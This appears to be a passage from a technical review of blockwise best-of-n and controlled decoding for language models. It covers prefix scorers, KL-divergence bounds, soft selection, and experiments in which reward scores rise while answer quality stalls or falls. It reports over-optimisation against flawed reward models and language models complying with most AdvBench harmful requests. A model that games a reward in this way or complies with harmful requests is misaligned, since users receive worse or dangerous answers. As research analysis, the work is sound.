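The value function is the only one of these that favours the opening with no route to the best response. Rashid and colleagues trace the problem to the value function's dependence on the base model. They argue that guidance is meant to improve on that model, so the model's poor continuations shouldn't determine which openings look promising. They propose scoring each opening by its best possible ending. Searching through all endings would be impossible, so they train the scorer to make each text's score equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. If this holds everywhere, the score of any opening equals the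 reward of its best completion.

Scoring an opening by its best possible ending can overrate it for blockwise best-of-n. The base model still writes every candidate, so an excellent ending helps only if the model is reasonably likely to produce it. Suppose the risky opening led to a reward of 6 once in a thousand tries and −6 otherwise. Its best possible ending would still be worth 6, but four candidates would include it only 0.4% of the time, and the expected reward of the best candidate would be about −5.95. A suitable score must account for both what the base model tends to write and how much selection is still to come.

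### Training on fragments of human comparisons

A scorer trained directly on human comparisons doesn't need the base model's completions. As the first section described, Rashid and colleagues proved that an ordinary reward model could give fragments any score at all. Their proof concerns what the training permits, and a real model might still score fragments sensibly. To test this, they took 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest complete. Two people chose the summary that looked more promising in each pair, and the researchers compared these choices with the reward model's, leaving out ties.

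| Share of the summary shown | Agreement between people and reward model |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

On unfinished summaries, the reward model's preferences matched human preferences at about the rate expected by chance. However, each figure comes from only about ten pairs, so a model that was moderately accurate on them could easily have produced the same results.

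Their remedy was to train the reward model on fragments as well. If people preferred response A to response B, the training also treats the first ten tokens of A as better than the first ten of B, and likewise for other lengths. They compared this scorer with an ordinary reward model in token-by-token guidance, always picking the token with the highest combined score. Under a separate reward model, summaries averaged 2.06 with the new scorer and 1.57 with the ordinary one, with standard errors of about 0.2. In dialogue, both averaged −0.97. Training on fragments therefore seems to have helped with summaries but showed no benefit in dialogue.

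The method has a flaw, which Rashid and colleagues themselves pointed out a year later. Suppose the best answer about basil and two poor ones all begin with "Put the pot", while a mediocre answer begins with "Water it". People prefer the best answer to the mediocre one, and the mediocre answer to each of the poor ones. If the training data contain only these three comparisons, "Put the pot" loses two of them. The scorer learns to rate "Put the pot" 0.69 points below "Water it", although the best answer begins with "Put the pot". The score depends on how often good and bad endings appear in the dataset, and the base model may write them in quite different proportions.

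### Using an ordinary reward model at natural breaks

Li and colleagues keep the ordinary reward model but change the points at which it scores the text. They argue that it fails on fragments such as "Put the pot in" because they break off mid-thought, but remains accurate when the text so far forms a complete unit of meaning. To look for such points, their method ends a segment where the base model is uncertain about the next token.

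Li and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparison data with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, measuring how accurately scores for partial responses separated the preferred response from the rejected one. With their cuts, an ordinary reward model came closer to its accuracy on complete responses than two alternatives designed for unfinished text. One has the language model evaluate its own partial response, and the other is the weighted comparison of tuned and untuned models that TreeBoN uses. They found a similar pattern with another reward model and dataset, and conclude that where responses are cut matters more than which scorer is used. However, the two alternatives come from methods that usually use fixed-length blocks, so both factors may have contributed.

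They also compared the scores of partial responses with the scores of the same responses once complete. The correlation was considerably higher with their cuts, and it rose as the partial response got longer. They infer that the reward model's score approximates the value function at natural breaks, so they see no need to train a separate prefix scorer.

A high correlation doesn't show that the reward model is a value function, since a score that was always half the true value would correlate with it perfectly. In the same paper, longer prefixes of sampled responses get higher rewards on average, which also counts against the claim. A true value function can't rise on average as the base model writes, because the value of a text equals the average value of its continuations. The reward model seems to give higher scores for length itself, or for being further through the answer.

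This drift matters when candidates differ in length, as they do if each ends at its own natural break. Picking the highest score would then tend to favour the longer candidate. Li and colleagues test each block against a threshold that rises as the response gets longer, which avoids comparing candidates directly. With fixed-length blocks, most candidates in a round are equally long, so the drift largely cancels out, though a candidate that ends early is still at a disadvantage.

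### Accepting fixed blocks

In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) consider special block boundaries unnecessary. Their method, AdaSearch, uses fixed blocks and gives some blocks more candidates than others. They argue that training a prefix scorer adds overhead before generation and that looking for natural breaks adds overhead during it. They think fixed blocks suffice if the scorer is a process reward model, which is trained to rate intermediate steps.

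For dialogue, however, they use DeBERTa-v3-large-v2, a small ordinary reward model with about 0.3 billion parameters. They list it as a process reward model, but they also describe it as a general-purpose reward model fine-tuned on human preference data. Their dialogue results therefore can't show that process reward models make fixed blocks work. Those results are more useful as a test of whether an ordinary reward model can judge responses cut off at arbitrary points.

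For that test, Quamar and colleagues used 50 prompts from Anthropic's dataset and responses of up to 128 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, in 32-token blocks. They compared the score after each block with the final score. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's coefficient, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, partial and final scores therefore put two responses in the same order 71% of the time after one block and 92% after three.

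Scores after 32 tokens predict the final score, but only weakly. If partial and final scores are jointly normal, choosing among several drafts by a partial score that has a 0.51 correlation with the final score gives 51% of the gain from choosing by the final score itself.

The correlation can't show how much of this loss comes from the scorer's errors, because part of the final reward depends on text that doesn't exist yet. In the earlier toy model, where every token contributes equally, even a perfect value function would have a correlation of only 0.50 with the final reward after a quarter of the response. A correlation of 0.51 could therefore come from an excellent scorer in a task where much of the reward is still undecided, or from a poor scorer in a task where the opening determines almost all of it.

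The 0.97 is easier to overrate. After three blocks, the partial response contains at least three quarters of the final text, so the two scores are bound to agree closely. Also, in round three, blockwise best-of-n compares candidates that share their first 64 tokens, so the scorer has to rank them by the next 32. In the toy model, a perfect value function's correlation with the final reward at this point is 0.87 across unrelated responses, but only 0.71 among candidates with the same first two blocks. If the 50 prompts were pooled, that could also have raised the 0.97, since some questions get higher scores than others whatever the answer.

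A more direct test would fix the accepted text, sample several next blocks and have the base model complete each one many times. It would then compare the scorer's ranking of the blocks with the average final reward of their completions. Repeating this with blocks of 5, 20 and 50 tokens would show at what length the scorer stops distinguishing good candidates from bad ones.

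## How far from the base model does each block length lead?

Each selection can move the text further from the base model, even with a perfect scorer. The resulting KL divergence has an upper bound that depends only on the number of candidates and the number of selections, and block length determines how many selections are made per response.

### One selection among n candidates

Ordinary best-of-n makes a single selection. To see how far this moves the output from the base model, we can place all possible responses end to end on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from lowest to highest reward, with each covering a stretch equal to its base probability. For the three basil answers in the first section, the fridge answer covers 0 to 0.5, daily watering covers 0.5 to 0.8, and the windowsill answer covers 0.8 to 1. Sampling from the base model is equivalent to picking a random point on the line and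 taking the response there. Best-of-n picks n random points and keeps the response at the rightmost one.

Beirami and colleagues use this picture to derive the bound. The rightmost point lies below u only if all n points do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a single random point has density 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is the average logarithm of their ratio. If U is the position of the rightmost point, then

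k(n) = E[ ln( n·Uⁿ⁻¹ ) ] = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ ln U ]

The average of ln U is −1/n, so

k(n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 nats for two candidates, 0.64 for four, 1.20 for eight and 2.93 for fifty.

The formula compares positions on the line, but the user sees only the response, which doesn't show where in its stretch the point fell. Losing that information cannot increase the KL divergence, so k(n) is an upper bound on the KL divergence for best-of-n. Earlier papers commonly treated it as the exact value. In the basil example, best-of-4 gives the windowsill answer 59% of the time, daily watering 35% and the fridge 6%. The KL divergence is 0.56 nats, below the bound of 0.64.

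Beirami and colleagues assume that there are finitely many responses and that no two have the same reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound under weaker conditions that allow ties. The bound is exact when the reward varies continuously and no two responses share the same reward.

Best-of-n gains reward efficiently for the amount it drifts. In the basil example it gets an average reward of 1.53, and any distribution with that average reward must have a KL divergence of at least 0.53 from the base model. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text, best-of-n becomes equivalent in the limit to the distribution with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. In numerical tests with random distributions over more than 1,000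 outcomes, the KL divergence between the two was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

A threshold rule, which samples until a response reaches a set reward, diverges further from the base model than best-of-n does for the same win rate. If a quarter of the base model's responses qualify, the rule needs four tries on average, and Beirami and colleagues' formulas give a KL divergence of 1.39 nats and a win rate of 87.5% against the base model. Best-of-7 has the same win rate at about 1.09 nats, but it always generates seven responses.

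### Adding up the rounds

Blockwise best-of-n makes one such selection per round. The probability of a response is the probability of its first block, times that of its second block given the first, and so on. This holds for both the guided system and the base model, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per block. Averaging that sum gives the chain rule for KL divergence: the total drift is the sum of the expected drifts in the separate rounds. Each round contributes at most k(n), whatever text came before. Beirami and colleagues' bound follows:

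KL(guided ‖ base) ≤ E[ number of blocks ] · k(n)

The number of blocks is the response length divided by B, rounded up. The table below gives the bound for a 128-token response with four candidates per round. The last column gives the number of complete responses at which ordinary best-of-n has the same bound.

| Block length | Number of blocks | KL bound (nats) | Equivalent number of whole responses |
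|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.55 | 34 |
| 16 | 8 | 5.09 | about 440 |
| 8 | 16 | 10.18 | about 72,000 |

At 2.55 nats, a typical guided response is about 13 times as likely as under the base model, and at 10.18 nats it is about 26,000 times as likely. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL values below 10 because models above that show significant signs of overfitting to the reward. Eight-token blocks with four candidates would just exceed that limit.

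The total drift from the base model depends on the number of blocks, so a block length that causes little drift in a short reply can cause a lot in an essay. With 32-token blocks and four candidates per block, the upper bound on drift for a 1,000-token response is 20.4 nats. Keeping the bound at 2.55 nats would require 250-token blocks.

The expected number of blocks is an average over guided responses, whose lengths may differ from the base model's. Each response's block count has to be rounded up before averaging. If half the guided responses have 20 tokens and half have 100, they take one and four 32-token blocks respectively, for an average of 2.5. Using the average length of 60 tokens would give only two.

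The bound applies to any scorer, because only the order of the scores affects which block the program keeps. A scorer that ranked blocks alphabetically would have the same bound as an exact value function and could cause just as much drift, but there would be no reason to expect it to improve the answers.

### When the bound overstates the drift

The bound is loose when the candidates are often identical, because choosing between identical blocks changes nothing. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while k(n) grows without limit as n increases.

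Single-token blocks often have this problem. In the earlier example, "pot" had a 95% chance of following "Put the". If one other token has the remaining 5%, the drift with four candidates depends on which token the scorer prefers:

| Preferred token | Its probability after selection | Actual KL (nats) | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common one | 0.99999 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| The rare one | 0.185 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

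If every position in a 128-token response were like this, the bound would be 81 nats, while the actual KL divergence would be between about 7 and 15 nats.

Longer blocks are less likely to repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between k(n) and the actual KL divergence of one selection is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent samples are identical. With four candidates, if two sampled blocks match once in 500 tries, k(4) is too high by less than 0.05 nats. Some prompts leave so little room for variation that even whole responses repeat. For "What is the capital of France?", k(n) was already clearly too high at about 20 samples from Google's small Gemma 2 9B model.

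Mudgal and colleagues plotted quality against KL divergence, but they used the upper bounds as the KL values for best-of-n and blockwise best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues point out that the actual trade-off for best-of-n is at least as good as such plots show. The same holds for blockwise selection, but the bound probably overstates KL more for short blocks because their candidates repeat more often. Plotting the bound can therefore make short blocks look worse than they are, including in the measured curves in the next section.

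The base model's token probabilities, if available, allow a better estimate. Beirami and colleagues propose a formula that uses n and the base probability of the selected response. It never exceeds k(n), and they conjecture that its average is still an upper bound on the KL divergence. They haven't proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated tests. The formula could also be applied to each block, since the KL divergences of separate rounds add up by the chain rule. In the example where the scorer prefers the rare token, the formula averages 0.16 nats, much closer to the actual 0.12 than k(n), which is 0.64.

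### Does a shorter block earn more reward for the same drift?

The following idealised case is this reference's own calculation. It uses the previous section's toy model of independent, normally distributed token rewards that add up, with a perfect scorer. Write c(n) for the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Each of m equal blocks then adds c(n)/√m to the expected reward, and all m rounds together give

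gain = c(n) · √m

Because the rewards are continuous, the KL bound is exact here, so KL = m · k(n). Substituting for m gives

gain = c(n) · √( KL / k(n) ) = [ c(n)/√k(n) ] · √KL

Block length no longer appears in the formula. At a given KL divergence, the gain depends only on the ratio c(n)/√k(n), which hardly changes with n:

| Candidates (n) | c(n) | k(n) | c(n)/√k(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1.28 |
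| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.93 | 1.31 |

Many small selections and one large selection therefore give almost the same reward for the same drift from the base model, but the small selections need far fewer candidates. Choosing among four candidates for each of four 32-token blocks raises the reward by 2.06, about as much as choosing among 31 whole responses, and produces about the same KL divergence as choosing among 34. The blockwise method generates 512 tokens, while 34 whole responses take 4,352.

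This pattern fits Mudgal and colleagues' length test, where six candidates per block matched fifty whole responses. Because they calculated both KL values from the bounds and k(50) is about three times k(6), their responses must have averaged about three blocks. In the idealised case, choosing among six candidates for each of three blocks would gain 2.19, compared with 2.25 for choosing among fifty whole responses.

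No method could do much better in this case. Mroueh proves that if the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then any method's gain is at most

σ · √( 2 · KL )

With σ = 1, the ratio in the table can't exceed 1.41, so best-of-n reaches 91% to 93% of the limit. Because of the square root, doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. In the idealised case, going from 32-token to 8-token blocks raises the gain from 2.06 to 4.12 and the KL divergence from 2.55 to 10.18. Heavier tails would allow a larger gain, because very good responses would be less rare.

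Short and long blocks no longer tie when the scorer is imperfect. Here the toy model includes scoring error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the scorer is assumed to always give the same text the same rating. The program still keeps the highest-scoring of four candidates, so the KL divergence is unchanged, but some of the drift now comes from selecting for scoring errors. The table compares each block length with ordinary best-of-n at the same KL divergence, using the numbers of whole responses given earlier.

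| Block length | Gain from blocks, perfect scorer | Gain from whole responses, perfect scorer | Gain from blocks, error 0.3 | Gain from whole responses, error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 2.06 | 2.09 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| 16 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 2.22 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 4.12 | 4.31 | 2.64 | 4.13 |

Short blocks would yield less reward for the same drift from the base model even if partial responses were as easy to score as complete ones. But they still raise the reward, and few users have the compute to generate the 72,000 whole responses in the last row, so the practical alternative to short blocks is often almost no gain.

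### Choosing at random among the candidates

With hard selection, the smallest step is from one candidate to two, which adds up to 0.19 nats per block. Over 128 single-token blocks, the bound already reaches 24.7 nats. Soft Best-of-n, the weighted draw mentioned earlier, allows smaller steps. Its selection rule is

P(candidate i) = exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ)

where rᵢ is the score of candidate i and λ, the temperature, sets how strongly the scores count. The first round of the basil example had scores of 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.9. At λ = 1, the windowsill block wins 54% of the time and the fridge block 5%. At λ = 0.25, the windowsill block wins 95% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and when λ is very large it samples from the unchanged base model.

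Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the resulting drift from the base model. If scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence of one selection is at most

ln( n / ( 1 + (n − 1) · exp(−R/λ) ) )

For four candidates, with R = 1 and λ = 2, the bound is 0.35 nats per block. The chain rule then gives a bound of 1.40 nats for four blocks, compared with 2.55 for hard selection. The formula is less useful at low temperatures because it approaches ln n, which is a weaker bound than k(n).

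*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* measures a different distance, from the target distribution to the method's output. For a fixed λ, finitely many possible outputs and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

KL(target ‖ output) ≤ sinh²( 1/(2λ) ) / n

where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The constant is 0.27 at λ = 1 but about 5,500 at λ = 0.1, so strong guidance may need many more samples. The output approaches the target for the reward used in the selection, so the result gives no protection against errors in that reward.

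The paper also claims that the 1/n rate can't be improved, but a direct calculation contradicts this. For two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1 and λ = 1, the KL divergence is 0.030 with two samples, 0.0066 with four and 0.0015 with eight. Each doubling of n cuts it to less than a quarter, so it falls roughly as 1/n².

### Why long blocks need so many samples

In the same paper's toy model, a sequence consists of m independent symbols, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and these rewards are averaged. The paper compares choosing each symbol separately with choosing among whole sequences, which it calls "blockwise" sampling. A block can therefore be read as either a complete response or a piece of a longer one.

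Long sequences are hard to improve by selection because good and bad symbols tend to cancel out in the average. For sequences of 200 symbols, the paper's bound implies that the best of 1,000 has at most about a 3% chance of beating the average reward by more than 0.16.

For Soft Best-of-n, the theorem bounds the distance to the target for one block. Write λ' = mλ for the temperature that applies to each symbol, and keep it fixed as m changes so that the target stays the same. Then

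KL(target ‖ output) ≤ ln( 1 + (ρᵐ − 1)/n ), where ρ = E[ exp(2r/λ') ] / E[ exp(r/λ') ]²

and r is the reward of a single symbol. The published statement has (ρ − 1)ᵐ instead of ρᵐ − 1, but its proof supports the version given here. Since ρ is greater than 1 unless all symbols have the same reward, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows exponentially with block length.

The next table shows this calculation for 128 fair coin flips, where heads has a reward of 1, tails has a reward of 0 and λ' = 1. The total KL divergence from the target should be at most 0.1 nats, split equally among the symbols. The second column gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to meet this limit. The bound holds because selecting from n samples can make an output at most n times as likely as before.

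| Symbols per block | Samples per block: minimum possible | Samples per block: enough by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 274 |
| 8 | 3 | 591 |
| 32 | 34 | 19,300 |
| 128 | 1.3 million | about 5 × 10¹¹ |

The theorem's bounds are conservative, and about 11 samples are enough for single symbols. But choosing among whole sequences needs at least 1.3 million, so the loose bound doesn't explain the advantage of short blocks in this setting. That advantage requires knowing the reward of each symbol.

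Real text has no such separate rewards, but the same idea applies if the scorer gives the soft value described in the previous section. If each round uses soft selection with λ = β, the probability of choosing each block approaches its probability under the target distribution as n grows. The whole response then approaches the target distribution at any block length, and its KL divergence from the base model approaches the target's. Hard selection has no such limit, because it pushes towards the highest score again in every round. Soft selection with the ordinary value function leads to a different distribution, which generally depends on block length.

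Soft selection can also limit the damage from a poor reward model. Aminian and colleagues tested it on whole responses from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They selected responses with either a stronger or a weaker reward model and used a language model to judge quality. With the weaker reward model, response quality under ordinary best-of-n fell when n was large, and soft selection reduced the decline. Their theory suggests that hard selection is preferable when the reward is accurate and that some intermediate temperature can do better when it isn't. The theory compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that soft selection will do better in a particular case. The experiment also made only one selection per response, whereas in blockwise selection the reward model's errors could affect every round.

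## Do shorter blocks give better answers or only higher scores?

Selecting each block by its score raises the score almost automatically. To tell whether the text has also improved, we need a second measure that wasn't used in the selection. Mudgal and colleagues used one in most of their experiments, and several later papers allow a similar check.

### The original experiments

The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, and the prefix scorers were fine-tuned copies of it. For dialogue and summaries, PaLM 2-L, a much larger model of the same family, compared each guided response with one from the base model, and the researchers counted how often the guided response won.

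They compared blockwise selection with best-of-n and with PPO, DPO and IPO, which train the base model itself. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward. DPO and IPO train on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. Here the model wrote both responses, and the one with the higher reward counted as better. Every method has a setting that controls how far it drifts from the base model to gain reward, so they drew a curve for each method and compared the curves at equal KL divergence.

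| Task | Measure | Blockwise against trained models | Blockwise against best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies in Reddit conversations | Length of the reply | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO | Equal |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Wins according to PaLM 2-L | Much better than PPO and IPO | Worse |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Wins according to PaLM 2-L | Better than IPO, the only one compared | Worse |

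In the length task, score and quality are the same thing, so the result measures only how well the search works. With an accurate scorer, choosing among six candidates per block did as well as choosing among fifty complete drafts.

Best-of-n's lead in the other two tasks is harder to interpret because best-of-n used the full reward model, which was more accurate than the prefix scorers. The lead also disappeared on dialogue when the same prefix scorer guided a larger PaLM 2 model.

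Length may also have inflated the win rates. Selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made the responses longer. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the guided responses won less often. The experiment can't show whether the shorter answers had lost useful detail or the judge had been favoring answers just for being longer.

A further test gave each method the same number of parallel drafts (4, 8 or 16). In the length task, blockwise selection on the original base model beat best-of-n on a DPO-trained model at every n, and its lead grew with n. The researchers varied the block length to trace the blockwise curves. They concluded that blockwise selection is strictly better even on a fixed budget, but their dialogue result, where the two methods tied with four candidates and the same kind of DPO-trained model, doesn't support so broad a claim. The budget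 also counted only generated text, not the extra scorer calls that blocks require.

### Block length at equal drift

Mudgal and colleagues tested block length directly by repeating the dialogue task with several lengths up to 32 tokens. They didn't try longer blocks because they expected the savings over best-of-n to disappear. At the same KL divergence, shorter blocks generally won fewer comparisons.

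The responses seem to have been short. In a related experiment, selecting among eight candidates per block added about 2.5 nats of drift to a DPO-trained model, and selecting among 32 moved the original base model about 5 nats. Dividing these figures by k(8) and k(32), the limits on drift per block from the previous section, gives about two blocks per response each time. If those blocks were 32 tokens long, a typical response had between 33 and 64 tokens.

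Comparing block lengths at equal KL also means comparing very different amounts of work. For a 48-token response with a KL bound of about 5 nats, the numbers are roughly these:

| Block length | Blocks | Candidates per block | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 32 | 1,536 |
| 16 | 3 | 13 | 624 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 240 |

The eight-token blocks therefore do worse in a comparison where sampling with them generates less than a sixth as much text. This experiment doesn't show which length is better for someone who is concerned about limited computation rather than drift.

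Scoring error is the most likely reason for the result, because candidates in short blocks differ less in value. In the earlier toy model of 200-token responses, a scorer with an error of 0.3 misorders two complete responses 9% of the time, two 20-token blocks 24% of the time, and two five-token blocks 35% of the time. The length task offers some support, since the noisier CD-FUDGE did much worse than CD-Q with the same selection rule and KL estimator.

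Greedy selection could also make short blocks perform worse. The value function scores each block as if the rest of the response will be sampled without selection, and shorter blocks mean more selection is still to come. But CD-Q's success in the length task shows that greedy selection need not do much harm. It may do more harm in dialogue, where a clarifying question can look weak until the advice that follows it. Testing the same block lengths with one candidate kept after each block, and then with several, would help to show how much greedy selection matters in dialogue.

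The KL axis could also account for part of the result, because it shows an upper bound that is looser for short blocks. The size of this effect depends on how often candidates repeat. Suppose two independent draws of the next token agree half the time, whatever came before. Two eight-token blocks then match with probability 1/256, and by Beirami and colleagues' inequality, the bound of 0.64 nats for four candidates is at most 0.09 too high. For four-token blocks, the same inequality gives no useful limit on the error. The loose bound might therefore explain poor results for blocks of a few tokens, but under this assumption it explains little at eight tokens and almost nothing at 16.

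*CoDe* (2025), which applies blockwise selection to diffusion models for images, is more favourable. It argues that blockwise best-of-n should trade off reward against divergence almost optimally, because it lies between two methods that are optimal or nearly so. This doesn't prove the claim, though the toy calculation in the previous section supports it for a perfect scorer. The claim is compatible with the dialogue experiment, which used an imperfect scorer and a separate judge, because a method can be nearly optimal at raising its score and still be worse at improving the text.

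### Newer work on guided search

Mathematics allows a cleaner check on quality because a final answer is either right or wrong, so no judge is needed. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, guide solutions one reasoning step at a time, using a process reward model to choose each step from several candidates.

They trained this scorer on complete steps. The target for each step combined a rating of the step itself with a bonus if the base model went on to reach the right answer:

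target = average over completions of ( step rating + γ^(steps remaining) · correct )

Here "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the bonus for steps far from the end. A block of fixed length would usually end in the middle of a step, and this scorer didn't learn to rate unfinished steps. Shorter fixed blocks would make the program rely on such ratings more often, so a test of block length with this scorer would also measure the effect of cutting steps partway through.

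The same paper also covers human values and tutoring. Guided search helped most where answers could be checked. For subjective goals, where the rewards were noisier, training the model on several objectives at once helped more than guided search. This would be expected if selection helps more when the score tracks answer quality more closely.

Another way to keep the score close to the quality is to use several scorers. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) score each block with several value functions, for goals such as helpfulness and safety. In every round, their program shifts weight towards whichever goal is doing worst, then keeps the block with the highest weighted total. It achieved better worst-case rewards than the methods they compared it with and won more comparisons judged by a language model. A block that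 gets a high score from one scorer and a low score from another is less likely to be chosen under this rule, which may give some protection against a single scorer's errors.

### Higher scores, similar ratings

Li and colleagues provide the clearest case of reward scores rising more than answer quality. They guided Mistral 7B, an open model, with several methods, then scored the responses with the reward model that had guided the selection and with a different reward model built on Llama 7B. They also had GPT-4 and Claude 3 each rate the responses from 1 to 10.

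| Method | Guiding reward model | Other reward model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 | 7.89 |
| Best-of-n | 7.61 | not reported | 7.45 | 7.79 |
| ARGS (single tokens) | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 | 7.92 |
| TreeBoN (long blocks) | 9.46 | not reported | 7.58 | 7.96 |
| Li and colleagues (blocks cut at uncertain points) | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 | 8.05 |

Best-of-n added 2.56 points of reward to the base model and 0.40 to the GPT-4 rating. Going from best-of-n to Li and colleagues' method added another 4.88 points of reward but only 0.20 to the rating, so the rating rose about a quarter as much per point of reward as before. The ratings may have had little room to rise because they were near the top of a ten-point scale. The second reward model has no such ceiling, yet its score rose by only 0.09 from the base model to Li and colleagues' method, while the first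 reward model's score rose by 7.44. The second model can register large improvements, since its score rose by 2.50 when it was used to guide Llama 7B.

Li and colleagues caution that different reward models have slightly different preferences, so a score from another model may not be informative. In the row for ARGS, the second reward model rated the responses 4 points below the base model's, but GPT-4 rated them higher than best-of-n's. At least one of these ratings must be a poor measure of quality here.

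The pattern was different on Llama 7B. Best-of-n raised the reward by 1.85 and the GPT-4 rating by 0.54. Li and colleagues' method then added another 0.65 to the reward and 0.48 to the rating. Each point of reward gained by working in blocks therefore came with a larger rise in rating than each point gained by choosing among complete drafts. The Mistral figures show that a large rise in reward can come with little improvement in rating, but not that it always does.

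A higher score didn't reliably make responses safer, either. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, unguided Mistral complied 71% of the time. TreeBoN nearly doubled the reward, but Mistral then complied 75% of the time. With Li and colleagues' method, it complied 63% of the time. On a second set of harmful requests, the rates were 85% for the base model, 90% with TreeBoN and 82% with Li and colleagues' method.

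In another test, they replaced the Llama reward model with a smaller one of 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 had rated unguided Llama 7B at 5.26 in the main experiment. With the small reward model, token-by-token guidance (ARGS) lowered the rating to 3.49, while their longer segments raised it to 5.48. Claude 3 gave ratings of 6.49 without guidance, 4.72 with ARGS and 6.26 with segments, so by that measure both methods made the answers worse. These results suggest that a weak reward model does the most damage when it guides every token. But the two methods also select text differently, and Li and colleagues found that ARGS loses quality when the base model and the reward model divide text into tokens differently. That mismatch may account for part of the drop with ARGS.

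None of these comparisons changes block length alone. They do show that scores from the reward model that guided the search can't establish which method produces better answers.

### How more selection can make answers worse

The ratings flattened on Mistral. With enough selection, quality can also fall while the score keeps rising. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how this over-optimisation works. In it, 96% of the base model's responses are decent and 4% are poor, but the scorer adds 0.65 to the score of every poor one. Two kinds of poor response, which together make up 1% of draws, then outrank even the best decent ones.

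With eight drafts, one of these two kinds appears about 8% of the time, so the program mostly chooses among decent responses. With 256 drafts, one appears 92% of the time, and the program always chooses it when it does. Average quality rises from 0.68 for a single draft to 0.75 for best-of-8, then falls to 0.29 for best-of-256, while the average score of the chosen response keeps rising.

The same thing happened with real models. Schweisthal and colleagues drew 512 solutions to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and selected among them with two reward models of similar size. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single draft to best-of-256.

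| Base model | OASST reward model (1.4 billion parameters) | Skywork reward model (1.7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the OASST reward model, the score of the selected solution kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5 4B, the strongest of the three base models, a single draft was better than selection at any n. The Skywork reward model improved all three. A reward model that helps a weak base model may therefore harm a strong one, because it can no longer distinguish the strong model's better answers from its worse ones.

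The scores don't show where the peak is. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate it from past responses whose true quality is known, using one response per prompt. Their cautious rule raises n only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement over a single draft. With Qwen3.5 4B and the OASST model, the n with the highest estimated accuracy was a harmful choice in 73% of trials. The cautious rule reduced this to 14%.

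### Is best-of-n a bad rule or a badly tuned one?

Theorists disagree about what follows from this. Huang and colleagues argued in 2025 that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best choice of n, except when answers are either right or wrong. They assumed the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses is small, and judged each method by its expected true reward. Under these conditions, a rule that penalises responses the base model rarely writes has better guarantees than best-of-n.

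Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, change both measures and reach the opposite conclusion. Multiplying every score by ten would change the squared error but not which response best-of-n picks, so they measure a reward model by how often it is wrong about which of two typical responses is better, counting a tie as half an error. They judge the output by its win rate against the base model. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the rule that Huang and colleagues favoured can be arbitrarily worse than a regularised variant that Sriraman and Block propose.

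Much of the dispute is about whether the size of a mistake matters. A win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as equal losses. That suits a chat assistant whose worst answers are merely dull, but it is less suitable where a rare bad answer does serious harm. Both sides accept that ordinary best-of-n gets worse if n is too large. Sriraman and Block's variant penalizes responses that are too unlikely under the base model, and they prove that its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

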